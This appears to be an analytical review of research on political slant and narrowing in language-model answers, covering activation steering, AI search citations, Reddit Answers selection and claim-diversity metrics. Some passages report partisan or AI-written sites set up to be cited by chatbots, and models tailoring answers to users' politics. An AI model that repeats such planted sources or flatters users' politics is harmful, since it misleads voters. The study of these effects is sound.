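Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reversed its stance when steered in *The Amplifying Mirror* but stayed balanced in the single-feature test. If alignment training had cut the link between the model's partisan activations and the text it writes, steering shouldn't have reversed its stance. The difference in steering strength could explain both results.

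A push along a feature with direction *d̂* changes the partisan score by *α*(*d̂*·*ω̂*). The dot product is small for all five features, so most of each push is in directions unrelated to party. At the same *α*, the whole partisan direction moved the score 8 to 27 times as far as the individual features did. The table's scale is uncertain, because a direction of length one should change the score by 6 when *α* is 6, but Tam reports 12. On either scale, the single features moved the score much less than the whole direction did.

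A weak push can leave the text unchanged even when the link is intact, because a model chooses between competing words. Suppose a balanced continuation leads a partisan one by 3 points, and each unit of partisan score reduces that lead by half a point. The anti-Biden feature would reduce the lead by 0.73 points, leaving the balanced continuation ahead, while the whole direction would reduce it by 6 points, putting the partisan one ahead. If the lead in the base model were only half a point, either push would be enough to reverse it. In this example, alignment training has strengthened the preference for balanced text without cutting the link.

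Kabir and colleagues give another reason not to expect much from single features. They measured how much political features changed the model's next-word probabilities after "In my opinion,". In Gemma, at least three quarters of the features had practically no effect, while a few had a large one. Two policy features could easily both be among those with practically no effect. *SAE-SSV* (2025) avoids this problem by combining a set of features into one direction, which it uses to steer Llama 3.1 8B's politics, among other tasks.

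The two experiments may also have used different prompt formats. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the model continues the sentence in the style of a news article, but in *The Neutral Mask* it often starts again with a chatbot's explanation, the kind of text that alignment training rewards. The most useful comparison would be with the text the aligned model writes from the same 12 openings after a push along the whole direction. Tam included that push as a control and reports its scores, but not the text.

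### Functional and structural neutrality

Tam calls the aligned model's neutrality functional, because its text is balanced. A structurally neutral model would have no partisan direction to activate. The aligned model isn't structurally neutral, since a probe can predict party from its activations and strong steering can change its arguments. But these results don't show that the direction came from the base model, or that alignment training left it unchanged.

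Research on sycophancy shows that alignment training can strengthen existing directions in a model's activations as well as preserve them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined the tendency to follow misleading cues in a prompt. Base models almost never followed these cues, and their activations contained only a faint trace of the corresponding direction. Alignment training made that direction three to five times stronger and reoriented it so that it affected the answers. Following a user's politics is a form of sycophancy, so the training that teaches a model to sound balanced might also make it more responsive to a user's party.

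Tam studied one model family and warns that others may differ. Some evidence already suggests that they do. Gemma accepted rightward steering that made Llama refuse, and Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 reacted in opposite ways when judging bias.

Structural neutrality would also be a poor goal, because even an unbiased model has to recognise partisan arguments, if only to detect when its own answer omits one side. The concern for readers is whether ordinary use can turn that knowledge into a slanted answer.

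Kim and colleagues warn that providers might deliberately use steering to deliver biased answers. Tam is more concerned about unintentional steering, in which a model infers a user's party during a conversation and its activations shift toward that party. Models' answers do shift toward users' stated politics, but neither of Tam's papers tests whether the partisan direction is responsible. A researcher could add "As a conservative Republican" to a set of questions, measure the change in the partisan score, and then remove the direction while the model answers. If the answers no longer shifted toward the user's politics, that would be strong evidence that the direction is responsible for the shift.

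## Generated answers compared with search results

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and Google shows a generated summary above its links for many queries. A model with no political lean could still write a slanted answer if it drew on slanted sources. Most audits of AI search count the sites that the systems cite. Fewer examine what the answers take from those sites, or whether a list of links would have served readers better.

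### One question by three routes

For the carbon tax question, a search engine shows about ten titles with short extracts, and the reader decides which to open. A chatbot that answers from memory may have been trained on thousands of pages about the tax, but it keeps no record of which page each claim came from. If it names a source, it generates the name in the same way as the rest of the text, and the source may not exist.

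Retrieval-augmented generation adds several choices between the question and the answer. The model first turns the question into one or more search queries, and a query about economists' support for the tax will fetch different pages from one about heating bills. It often sends these queries to an ordinary search engine, as Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Web search in Latin America*, so it can inherit that engine's ranking. The system then selects which results the model will use.

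| | Ranked links | Answer from memory | Retrieval-augmented generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sources? | The search engine ranks them, and the reader picks | The developer, when it assembled the training data | The search service and the model |
| Who writes the words? | The author of each page | The model | The model, using other people's pages |
| What can the reader trace? | Each claim to a page and its publisher | Nothing reliably | Claims with links, if the reader opens them |
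| What can the reader compare? | Authors who disagree, in their own words | Only another generated answer | The cited pages, but not those the system fetched and left out |

According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search links. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines information from several pages.

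Users may also not realise whether their answer drew on a web search. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on requests for advice, with web search optional. GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the requests and GPT-5 for 20%. Newer models may search more often, and there is more reason to search for election news than for advice about a marriage.

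### Eleven thousand queries, few of them political

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of these routes, covers five systems and uses 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google. The systems are GPT-4o-mini without web search, the same model with web search, Perplexity's search service with a Grok model writing the answers, Google's AI Overviews, and Google's ordinary links.

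| | GPT with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity with Grok | Google's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with at least one source | 97.0% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 99.8% |
| Average sources per query | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Share from encyclopaedias and reference sites | 27.3% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 11.0% |
| Share from news media | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Share from social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 13.4% |

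Huang and colleagues then listed the 100 sites that each system cited most. The list for GPT with search overlapped by 25% with the list for Google's links and by 24% with the one for AI Overviews, while Google's two lists overlapped by 68%. These figures are Jaccard similarities, which divide the number of shared sites by the number of different sites on the two lists together. If two lists of 100 share *n* sites,

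*J* = *n*/(200 − *n*),

so an overlap of 25% means that 40 of the 100 sites are the same, and 68% means that 81 are. GPT's sources are therefore less unusual than the 25% suggests. The lists also pool all 11,000 queries, so they don't show how often two systems cite the same site for the same question.

The types of source differ more clearly. GPT with search drew heavily on edited reference works and almost never on forums, which supplied about one in seven of Google's links. On a carbon tax, an encyclopaedia would cover the established arguments, while a forum might include a long-distance driver's objection that editors had not thought to seek out, along with many baseless claims.

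Huang and colleagues call the result an answer bubble, because each system gives its users a different selection of information, which they can't easily notice. This is almost the opposite of homogenisation across models, since a reader who switches systems will see new sources. Those sources may not offer new positions, though. In IssueBench, models from different companies expressed nearly the same stance on most issues.

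The evidence on politics itself is limited. Only 1,000 of the queries concern politics or news, and their most frequent words include "India", "court" and "president". People typed them around 2018, mostly to look something up, so few are likely to resemble a question about whether to adopt a policy. Huang and colleagues didn't measure political slant, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model, now several generations old.

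### Fewer hedges, and fewer words of certainty

*Answer Bubbles* also reports that search makes answers less tentative. Huang and colleagues counted hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "always" and "never". Compared with GPT-4o-mini's answers from memory, the same model's answers with web search had a 40% lower rate of hedging words, and AI Overviews had a 60% lower rate. The abstract says that confident language was preserved, but the paper's table shows that words of certainty also fell, by about 30% with web search and 50% in AI Overviews.

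| | GPT from memory | GPT with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Hedging words per 100 words | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Words of certainty per 100 words | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hedging words per answer (length × rate) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Words of certainty per answer (length × rate) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Hedging fell somewhat faster than certainty. The rough estimates in the last two rows suggest that GPT's answers contained about as many hedges with search as without it. The answers were longer with search, and most of the extra words were plain statements.

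Only the comparison between the two GPT versions isolates the effect of search. A Gemini model generates the AI Overviews, so the 60% difference also reflects differences between Gemini and GPT. Perplexity's answers contained 2.2 hedging words per 100, only slightly fewer than GPT's answers without search, so search doesn't seem to necessarily reduce hedging much.

The comparison also lacks a human baseline. Huang and colleagues compared the summaries with another generated answer, so their results can't show that generated summaries remove doubts their sources expressed. For advice questions, Goyal and colleagues provide a human baseline by comparing people's Reddit comments with answers from Reddit's own AI search tool and from two GPT models that had to search the web.

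| Words per 100 | Reddit comments | Reddit's AI answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Certainty | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Reddit's tool hedged more than the commenters it quoted, GPT-5 hedged about as much as they did, and all three systems used fewer words expressing certainty than the commenters. These results don't fit the idea that generated answers generally sound more confident than human writing. However, forum comments are only one kind of writing, and the two GPT models rarely used Reddit as a source.

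Word counts are also a poor test of whether an answer presents a contested position as settled. "A carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions" is a flat assertion, but it contains neither a hedge nor a word of certainty. A fall in both kinds of word could therefore mean that more of the answer consists of flat assertions. That would improve an answer about who won a World Cup but could hide a disagreement in one about a carbon tax, and *Answer Bubbles* doesn't distinguish the two cases.

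### Cited sources that leave little trace

A page can be listed as a source for an answer without contributing much to the text. To measure how much each page contributed, Huang and colleagues split answers to 1,100 queries per system into individual factual claims. A classifier then estimated the probability that a passage on each cited page supported each claim. They scored each type of source by how far its pages' support for the claims was above or below the average for all pages cited in the same answer.

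| Type of cited page | GPT with search (percentage points) | AI Overviews (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government sites | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Social media and forums | Too few to measure | −22.1 |
| Pages with a negative tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Highly subjective pages | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| Pages under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 |

The result for short pages is mostly an artefact of scoring each page by its best-matching passage, since a long page has more passages that might match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over passages instead, in a smaller sample, the gap nearly disappeared for AI Overviews and slightly reversed for GPT. The forum result may have the same problem if forum pages yield little text, and it depends heavily on 149 Reddit pages.

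The score also captures only part of a page's influence. Suppose an answer on the carbon tax makes ten claims and cites four pages. Three of the pages each support eight claims in favour of the tax, and the fourth supports only the claim that other countries might not follow. The fourth page would look badly under-used, even though it supplied the one argument the others lacked.

The result for negative pages could matter more for politics. Pages that oppose a proposal probably have a more negative tone than pages that support it. If AI Overviews draw less on negative pages, they might under-represent the case against a carbon tax, and also the case against abolishing one. This would favour whatever was proposed, whether by the left or the right. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, which would require labelling each page's stance as well as its tone.

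### Whose news the systems cite

In November 2026, Kerche and colleagues compared the news sources behind search results and generated answers. They selected 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Haiti, and searched for them on Google, Bing and Yahoo and asked GPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok about them. They varied the query language and user location to imitate residents, emigrants, tourists and foreigners, making 49,207 requests in total.

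The language models generally returned a less diverse set of news sources than the search engines. When residents asked in their own language about events in their country, 41.3% of the news sources from search engines were domestic, and the share from language models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For other kinds of user, neither had a consistently higher domestic share.

The study measures where the sources come from, which doesn't show whether the answers omitted any side's arguments. Domestic sources don't necessarily add a different viewpoint. For example, if a government's supporters own Peru's newspapers, a foreign news agency may still interview the government's Peruvian opponents.

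The sources cited in Britain show a clearer political pattern. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT used the Guardian, a centre-left newspaper, in 58% of its answers to news queries. It cited the conservative Telegraph in 4%, the right-wing channel GB News in 3% and the Daily Mail in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries and Perplexity used it for 36%, but ChatGPT used it less often than GB News.

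IPPR attributes the differences partly to business arrangements. The Guardian has licensed its articles for use by AI companies, while the BBC has tried to block those companies from using its content. A chatbot's political mix of sources could therefore change when a contract expires, even if the model stays the same. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that such agreements suit only large publishers, because an AI company can't negotiate with every blog and local newspaper. However, counting outlets doesn't measure the stance of the answers, because a Guardian report may quote all the parties to a dispute.

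### Partisan sites posing as local newspapers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested a more deliberate way of influencing what chatbots cite. Two of its analysts described the test in a September 2026 article in Politico magazine, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length. They picked 12 partisan websites that present themselves as independent local news outlets, six on the left and six on the right, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues those sites had recently covered.

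The chatbots cited at least one of the partisan sites in 81 of 168 answers (48.2%). Thirteen of these answers cited no other source in the text, although they listed others at the end. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan. The share of answers citing a partisan site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer changes its share by about four points.

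Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest the gap may exist because the left-leaning sites publish much more often, not because the chatbots are biased.

These figures don't show how often voters come across such sites, because NewsGuard based its questions on what the sites had covered. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its subscribers can see a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites, according to an announcement reposted by beSpacific, *NewsGuard’s Reliability Ratings Now Appear in ChatGPT and Gemini Responses*. It also promotes its own chatbot as free of sites posing as local news.

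NPR, the American public radio network, got a similar result in its own test in October. It asked ChatGPT about competitive U.S. House races, and about half of the answers (19) cited a network of sites that promote Democrats, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), so a system can search the web without promoting them.

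The same method also works for the right. The Ballot Brief is an AI-written election guide that one person set up to influence chatbots' answers. The Washington Post found it in 22% of ChatGPT's answers about the election and 75% of Copilot's, in tests quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests.

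A questionnaire given to a model without web access would not detect this slant, because it comes from the documents the system retrieves. Its direction depends on who publishes the most pages that match voters' questions. Few people write about a single House district, so 16 articles can make up a large part of what a system finds. Slanting answers about a carbon tax this way should be much harder, because thousands of pages discuss it.

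Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a far larger test, with 3,136 prompts for four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of election answers in the test failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. An answer counts towards the 90% if it fails on any one of the criteria, so the figure doesn't show how often answers failed on choice of sources.

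### Which comments survive on Reddit

Researchers can study selection more closely in Reddit Answers, the AI search tool of the discussion site Reddit, because they can read the comments it left out. In September 2026, Goyal and colleagues reported an audit of the tool using 10,000 questions from 20 communities that give advice on money, health, law and personal life. They submitted each question three times and collected 14.68 million comments from the threads the tool had retrieved.

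Reddit users vote comments up or down, and the tool strongly favoured comments that were already popular. The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment left out. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Selected comments were also about one-sixth as likely to carry Reddit's "controversial" label, although this gap narrowed after Goyal and colleagues accounted for features such as score and position.

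The tool then rewrote what it had selected. "I", "me" and similar words fell from 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. A comment such as "I switched banks and regretted it" might become a general warning about switching banks, which hides that it rests on one person's experience.

None of the communities was political. If the tool treated a thread about a carbon tax in the same way, the community's minority views would mostly disappear before the model started writing. A forum of mostly environmentalists would lose arguments against the tax, while one of mostly truck drivers would lose arguments for it. The tool typically combines about seven communities in one answer, which might restore some balance, but it doesn't choose them for political variety.

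### How seldom readers open the sources

Links protect readers only if they open them. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that people clicked on ordinary Google results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. According to the figures that Huang and colleagues cite, they clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits. At that rate, very few readers of a summary about Michigan's House race would have opened the Kalamazoo Beacon and noticed that it covers only one candidate.

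The 1% is a direct measure, but the halving of clicks is harder to interpret because Google doesn't show summaries at random. In Huang's data, they appeared for 84% of business queries and 32% of travel queries. Some of the difference in clicks probably comes from the type of query, since someone planning a trip may need to open a site whatever Google shows, while someone who wants a definition may not.

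Fewer visits to websites could also reduce the material available for chatbots to retrieve. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that with fewer visitors, publishers lose advertising income and volunteer projects such as Wikipedia lose donors, so both might write less. Sites that never needed readers would be unaffected, including partisan sites whose owners care only whether a chatbot cites them.

### What people would have read instead

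The best defence of generated answers is that ordinary search is flawed too, because search engines also rank, omit and personalise results, and few people read past the first links. If someone would otherwise read only one page by one author, a summary may well show them more sides.

Kerche and colleagues provide some evidence that search engines can also narrow the information people see. The search engines in their study gave Latin American residents mostly foreign news. They also cite research showing that a single results page can look varied while results across many queries converge on the same popular sites. However, other research they cite found that search engines can expose people to more varied sources than social media or going directly to a favourite news site.

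In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions they had written about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the search results did. The scoring was lenient toward the search engines, because a page of results passed if even one relevant link did more than repeat the falsehood. A person who opened only the top result might have missed that link.

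The generated summaries above search results were worse than the links at debunking false stories. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. People get these summaries without asking for them, and Google's users can't turn them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

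All these questions had a correct answer, so the test shows that chatbots can be better than links at rejecting a falsehood, but not that they are better at setting out a real disagreement.

A summary of several search results could show readers both sides of a contested question more often than a single page would. Suppose a search about a carbon tax returns ten one-sided pages, six in favour and four against. A reader who opens one page sees only one side. A summary based on three pages chosen at random would include both sides 80% of the time, since only 24 of the 120 possible sets of three are one-sided. This assumes that the model uses all three pages fairly, which is doubtful given the evidence on under-used sources.

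An early experiment suggests that readers may not get this benefit. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, compared conversational search with ordinary web search. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, it found that conversational search can increase selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that agrees with one's view. The effect was strongest when the system reinforced what the user already believed.

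The identity-cue experiments of 2026 support part of that finding. They show that newer models still adapt their answers to users' stated politics, the kind of reinforcement that made selective exposure worse. But *DeliberationBench* found almost no change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans after conversations about policy. It had no group using ordinary search, so it can't substitute for repeating the 2024 experiment with current systems.

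Even a summary that shows both sides can narrow the range of information readers see collectively if they all get the same one. In practice, the summaries vary. When the same query was run twice, Reddit Answers retrieved exactly the same posts 42% of the time for queries from large communities and 25% of the time for those from small ones. When it retrieved the same posts, its text was usually almost identical, so the variation between answers came almost entirely from the search step.

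## How many different claims models make

Researchers measure homogenisation by counting different claims, because two answers about a carbon tax can make the same four points without sharing a sentence. Comparing only the answers' wording, or only the sites they cite, would overestimate their variety. The largest study of this kind found that newer models make more varied claims than older ones, but less varied claims than ordinary search results contain.

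### From answers to a number

A researcher first gives a model many differently worded requests about one topic. A second model splits the answers into claims, which are short statements that make sense on their own. For example, "A carbon tax cuts emissions cheaply but raises heating bills" contains two claims. The researcher then groups claims that mean the same thing, so "carbon taxes make heating more expensive" counts as the same claim as "a carbon tax raises heating bills".

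Grouping claims is the hardest step, because the usual software for comparing sentences scores opposites as near matches. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, give the example of "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added, which have a similarity of 0.94, where identical sentences would score 1. In politics, this method could group a claim with its denial. Wright and colleagues therefore used an entailment model and treated two claims as the same only if each followed from the other.

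The last step turns the sizes of the groups into one number. Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears a thousand times. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places, takes frequency into account:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

Here *p* is the share of all claims that fall in a given group, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model's answers about a carbon tax contain four claims:

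| Claim | Share (*p*) | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts emissions cheaply | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| It raises heating bills | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Other countries may not follow | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Governments shouldn't steer energy use | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.940 |

Here *D* is e^0.940, or about 2.6, so the answers are as diverse as a set of 2.6 equally common claims. If four claims each had a share of 0.25, *D* would be 4. Ratios of *D* are meaningful, so a set with a *D* of 20 is twice as diverse as one with a *D* of 10.

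### Why samples need equal coverage

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 claims from each of two models. The first model can make about 100 distinct claims on the topic, and a sample of 1,000 is enough to find nearly all of them. The second can make 5,000, so a sample of the same size must miss at least four fifths of them. Comparing samples of equal size would therefore underestimate how many more distinct claims the second model can make.

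Ecologists face the same problem when they compare a field with a rainforest. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, recommend comparing samples with equal coverage. For a language model, coverage is the share of its total output on a topic that belongs to groups already in the sample. A researcher can estimate it from the rarest groups:

*V* = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂),

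where *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ the number of groups with one claim and *f*₂ the number with two. Many claims that appear only once suggest that many more remain unseen. If the first model's sample has 50 groups with one claim and 25 with two, its coverage is about 95%. If the second has 400 and 100, its coverage is about 60%. The researcher would then discard claims at random from the first sample until its coverage also fell to 60%, and compare the two values of *D*.

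### Seventy million claims

The 2026 revision of Wright and colleagues' study covers 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between November 2022 and August 2025. The researchers inserted 155 topics into 200 writing requests from IssueBench, leaving out creative tasks such as songs. Each model answered once from memory and once with retrieved web pages, which produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic.

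| Source of the claims | Average *D* per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Best model (GPT-5) | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues call this a minimum because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples, which they did not trim to match.

Grouping errors could work in the other direction. About 14% of the ungrouped claims that the researchers checked belonged in an existing group. Each missed match makes a set of claims look more diverse. Forty human authors probably word the same point in more ways than one model does, so these errors may inflate the figure for search more than the figures for models. Wright and colleagues report a single error rate for all the text, so the size of this effect is unknown.

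Diversity rose from older to newer versions in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. This is good evidence that models do not inevitably become more repetitive, but it depends on counting claims. When Wright and colleagues instead measured how similar whole answers were, most models had barely changed. They prefer the claim count because it picks up smaller differences. However, a model that adds more dates, names and figures to the same basic argument would also score higher.

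Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, *D* was 219 higher for small models and 186 lower for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same facts. Small models may also make more mistakes, each of which can count as a new claim. The comparison covers only the other three families because OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models.

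Retrieval raised *D* by an average of 657, and by more for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those about most other countries. The gain was larger where the search results were more diverse (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues searched from the United States.

That benefit could disappear if models increasingly retrieve AI-generated text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates models that retrieve documents they wrote themselves, and finds that the range of their answers narrows. It adds that filtering out AI-written pages wouldn't solve the problem, because people may ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the article themselves.

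Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. All the requests were in English, and someone who asked in the local language might get different claims.

### About fifteen contested topics

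Wright and colleagues describe their 155 topics as a mix of controversial and uncontroversial but don't say which are which. By a fairly generous count, 15 are policies, practices or ideas that people regularly argue about in politics: nuclear weapons, pornography, prisons, same-sex marriage, free speech, universal basic income, political correctness, feminism, censorship, artificial intelligence, renewable energy, capitalism, autonomous vehicles, affirmative action and *Roe v. Wade*. Dozens more are politicians or events that people interpret differently, such as Narendra Modi and the Falklands War. The rest include Clara Schumann, K-pop and the Qingming Festival.

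The averages therefore mostly describe what models write about people and history and can't show whether a model covers the arguments on a contested question. Even the 15 contested topics are subjects rather than questions, so in answers about universal basic income, the date of a trial in Finland counts as much as a reason to oppose the policy.

Wright and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could recalculate *D* for these 15 topics, separating arguments for and against from background facts. That would show whether the gap between models and search also exists for political arguments.

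### What the same score can hide

Hill-Shannon diversity does not depend on which side a claim supports. Ten equally common arguments have a *D* of 10 whether all ten support a carbon tax or five support it and five oppose it. A model's measured diversity could therefore rise through new arguments for the position it already favours.

Mistakes and trivia also raise the score. If a model invents a different estimate of a carbon tax's effect each time it answers, every estimate counts as a new claim. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance, which they didn't measure.

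The score also describes a collection of answers, while most people read only one. Suppose there are 12 claims worth knowing about a carbon tax. One system gives every user all 12, and another gives each user two at random. Over many answers, both have a *D* of 12, but each user of the second system sees only a sixth of the claims. If the claims vary with the user's politics, as the identity-cue experiments suggest they might, the collection could look diverse even if each reader gets only one side. With 200 requests per topic, Wright and colleagues measured the claims a population of users could see between them. Their results therefore describe homogenisation across one model's answers, not within a single answer.

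A low score is the right result when the facts are settled. If 200 answers all attribute most of the recent warming to human emissions, they are all correct. A model that named a different main cause each time would score higher by giving wrong answers.

### Narrower than the training text

A better test is whether models' writing varies less than people's writing about the same thing. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) use "generative monoculture" to mean output that varies less than the human-written text a model probably learned from. They compared people's reviews of 742 books on Goodreads with models' reviews of the same books. A classifier scored each review as negative (0) or positive (1), and they averaged the scores for each book.

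| Reviews written by | Books with an average score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, trained on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model was almost as critical as the human reviewers, so most of the narrowing came from later training. Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced its share from 82.1% to 58.1%, still far above the human figure. The models are old, but comparing versions of Llama 2 is still useful because they share a base model.

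Wu and colleagues also found a case where narrowing helped. Models' solutions to programming problems used a narrower range of methods than people's, but were more than twice as likely to be correct. People who rate answers prefer working code, and they may also prefer praise. Their preferences can therefore improve code but make reviews of a controversial book misleading. A preference for praise might also contribute to the many favourable texts about policies in IssueBench, although Wu and colleagues didn't test political writing.

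### Which solutions disappear

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tried to identify which ideas go missing from models' answers about climate policy, which neither a sentiment score nor a value of *D* shows. In September 2026 they reported on 29 models, including base and aligned versions from eight families. They asked each model 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times per version, which produced 92,800 answers. Another model extracted key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand.

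Aligned models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models did. They less often mentioned nuclear power, social and political change, or alternative economic systems. A second experiment on poverty and homelessness found similar gains and losses:

| Topic | Change in log-odds after alignment training | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy (large models) | +3.8 | 45 |
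| Nuclear power | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | 27 |
| Retraining for work | +2.4 | 11 |
| Reform of landlord laws | −3.1 | 0.05 |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.04 |

Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, but the multiplier applies to the odds of a mention, not the probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 30% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that share to about 95%, roughly tripling it.

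The changes don't consistently favour the left or the right. Universal basic income appeared more often, while landlord reform, another cause of the left, almost vanished. Nuclear power, which is often more popular on the right, also appeared less often. So models can lean towards one party and still leave out ideas from both the left and the right.

The newer models GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick mentioned carbon pricing and nuclear power more often than the older aligned models did, but mentioned social and economic change even less.

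The wording of the question probably explains part of the narrowing. Models had to write one sentence on the "best", "most efficient", "most promising" or "recommended" approach, so they had to choose. The answer also had to be "concrete", which favours wind farms over a new economic system, and aligned models are better at following such instructions. One aligned model took "concrete" to mean the material and recommended a reinforced concrete building. An open request to explain the options would be a fairer test of what models leave out when they have room.

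### From missing topics to the political agenda

Peter and colleagues connect these omissions to agenda-setting, a theory that McCombs and Shaw developed in 1972 from research on news coverage. According to this theory, the attention media give to a subject affects how important the public thinks it is. Newspapers can therefore influence politics by choosing which subjects to cover, even when they don't change anyone's opinion about those subjects.

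A chatbot could have a similar effect by repeatedly presenting some solutions and omitting others. Someone who asks how to cut emissions and reads about solar panels and carbon pricing may never consider changing how much people consume. They would then have no opinion on that option for a survey to measure, so the persuasion experiments would miss the effect. If enough voters never considered the option, politicians would have little reason to discuss it.

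Peter and colleagues measured only the first part of this process, how often topics appear in answers. Testing the rest would require giving people answers with different sets of solutions and then asking them, without showing them a list, which policies they think the government should consider.

They also warn against treating diversity as a goal in itself, because alignment training removes abusive and false material too. Someone has to decide which missing topics are valuable, and people with different politics will decide differently.

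### How knowledge could collapse

The effects could build up if people learn from narrow answers and pass on only what they learned. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, calls this knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. As an example of a narrow answer, Peterson imagines a model that answers "monetary policy" when asked what causes inflation. The answer isn't false, but it leaves out other schools of economics.

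Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. It works as follows:

1. In each round, 25 people choose whether to study in the traditional way, use a cheaper AI source or do neither.
2. Traditional study gives a person a random point from the whole curve. The AI source gives a point from the middle only, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.
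3. All these points become public, and the latest 100 define public knowledge.
4. People earn more for points that bring public knowledge closer to the true curve. They use the rewards from the previous round to judge which source is worth its price.
5. After ten rounds, a new generation assumes that public knowledge is all there is to know. Both sources now draw from this narrower range, and the process repeats.

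Step 4 makes collapse less likely. If everyone ignores the rare objections to a carbon tax, finding one becomes more valuable, and some people will pay to look. Collapse occurs when people notice this added value too slowly, or when the AI source is so cheap that they use it anyway.

Peterson measures the damage with the Hellinger distance between the true curve *p* and public knowledge *q*:

*H* = (1/√2) × √(∫(√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*).

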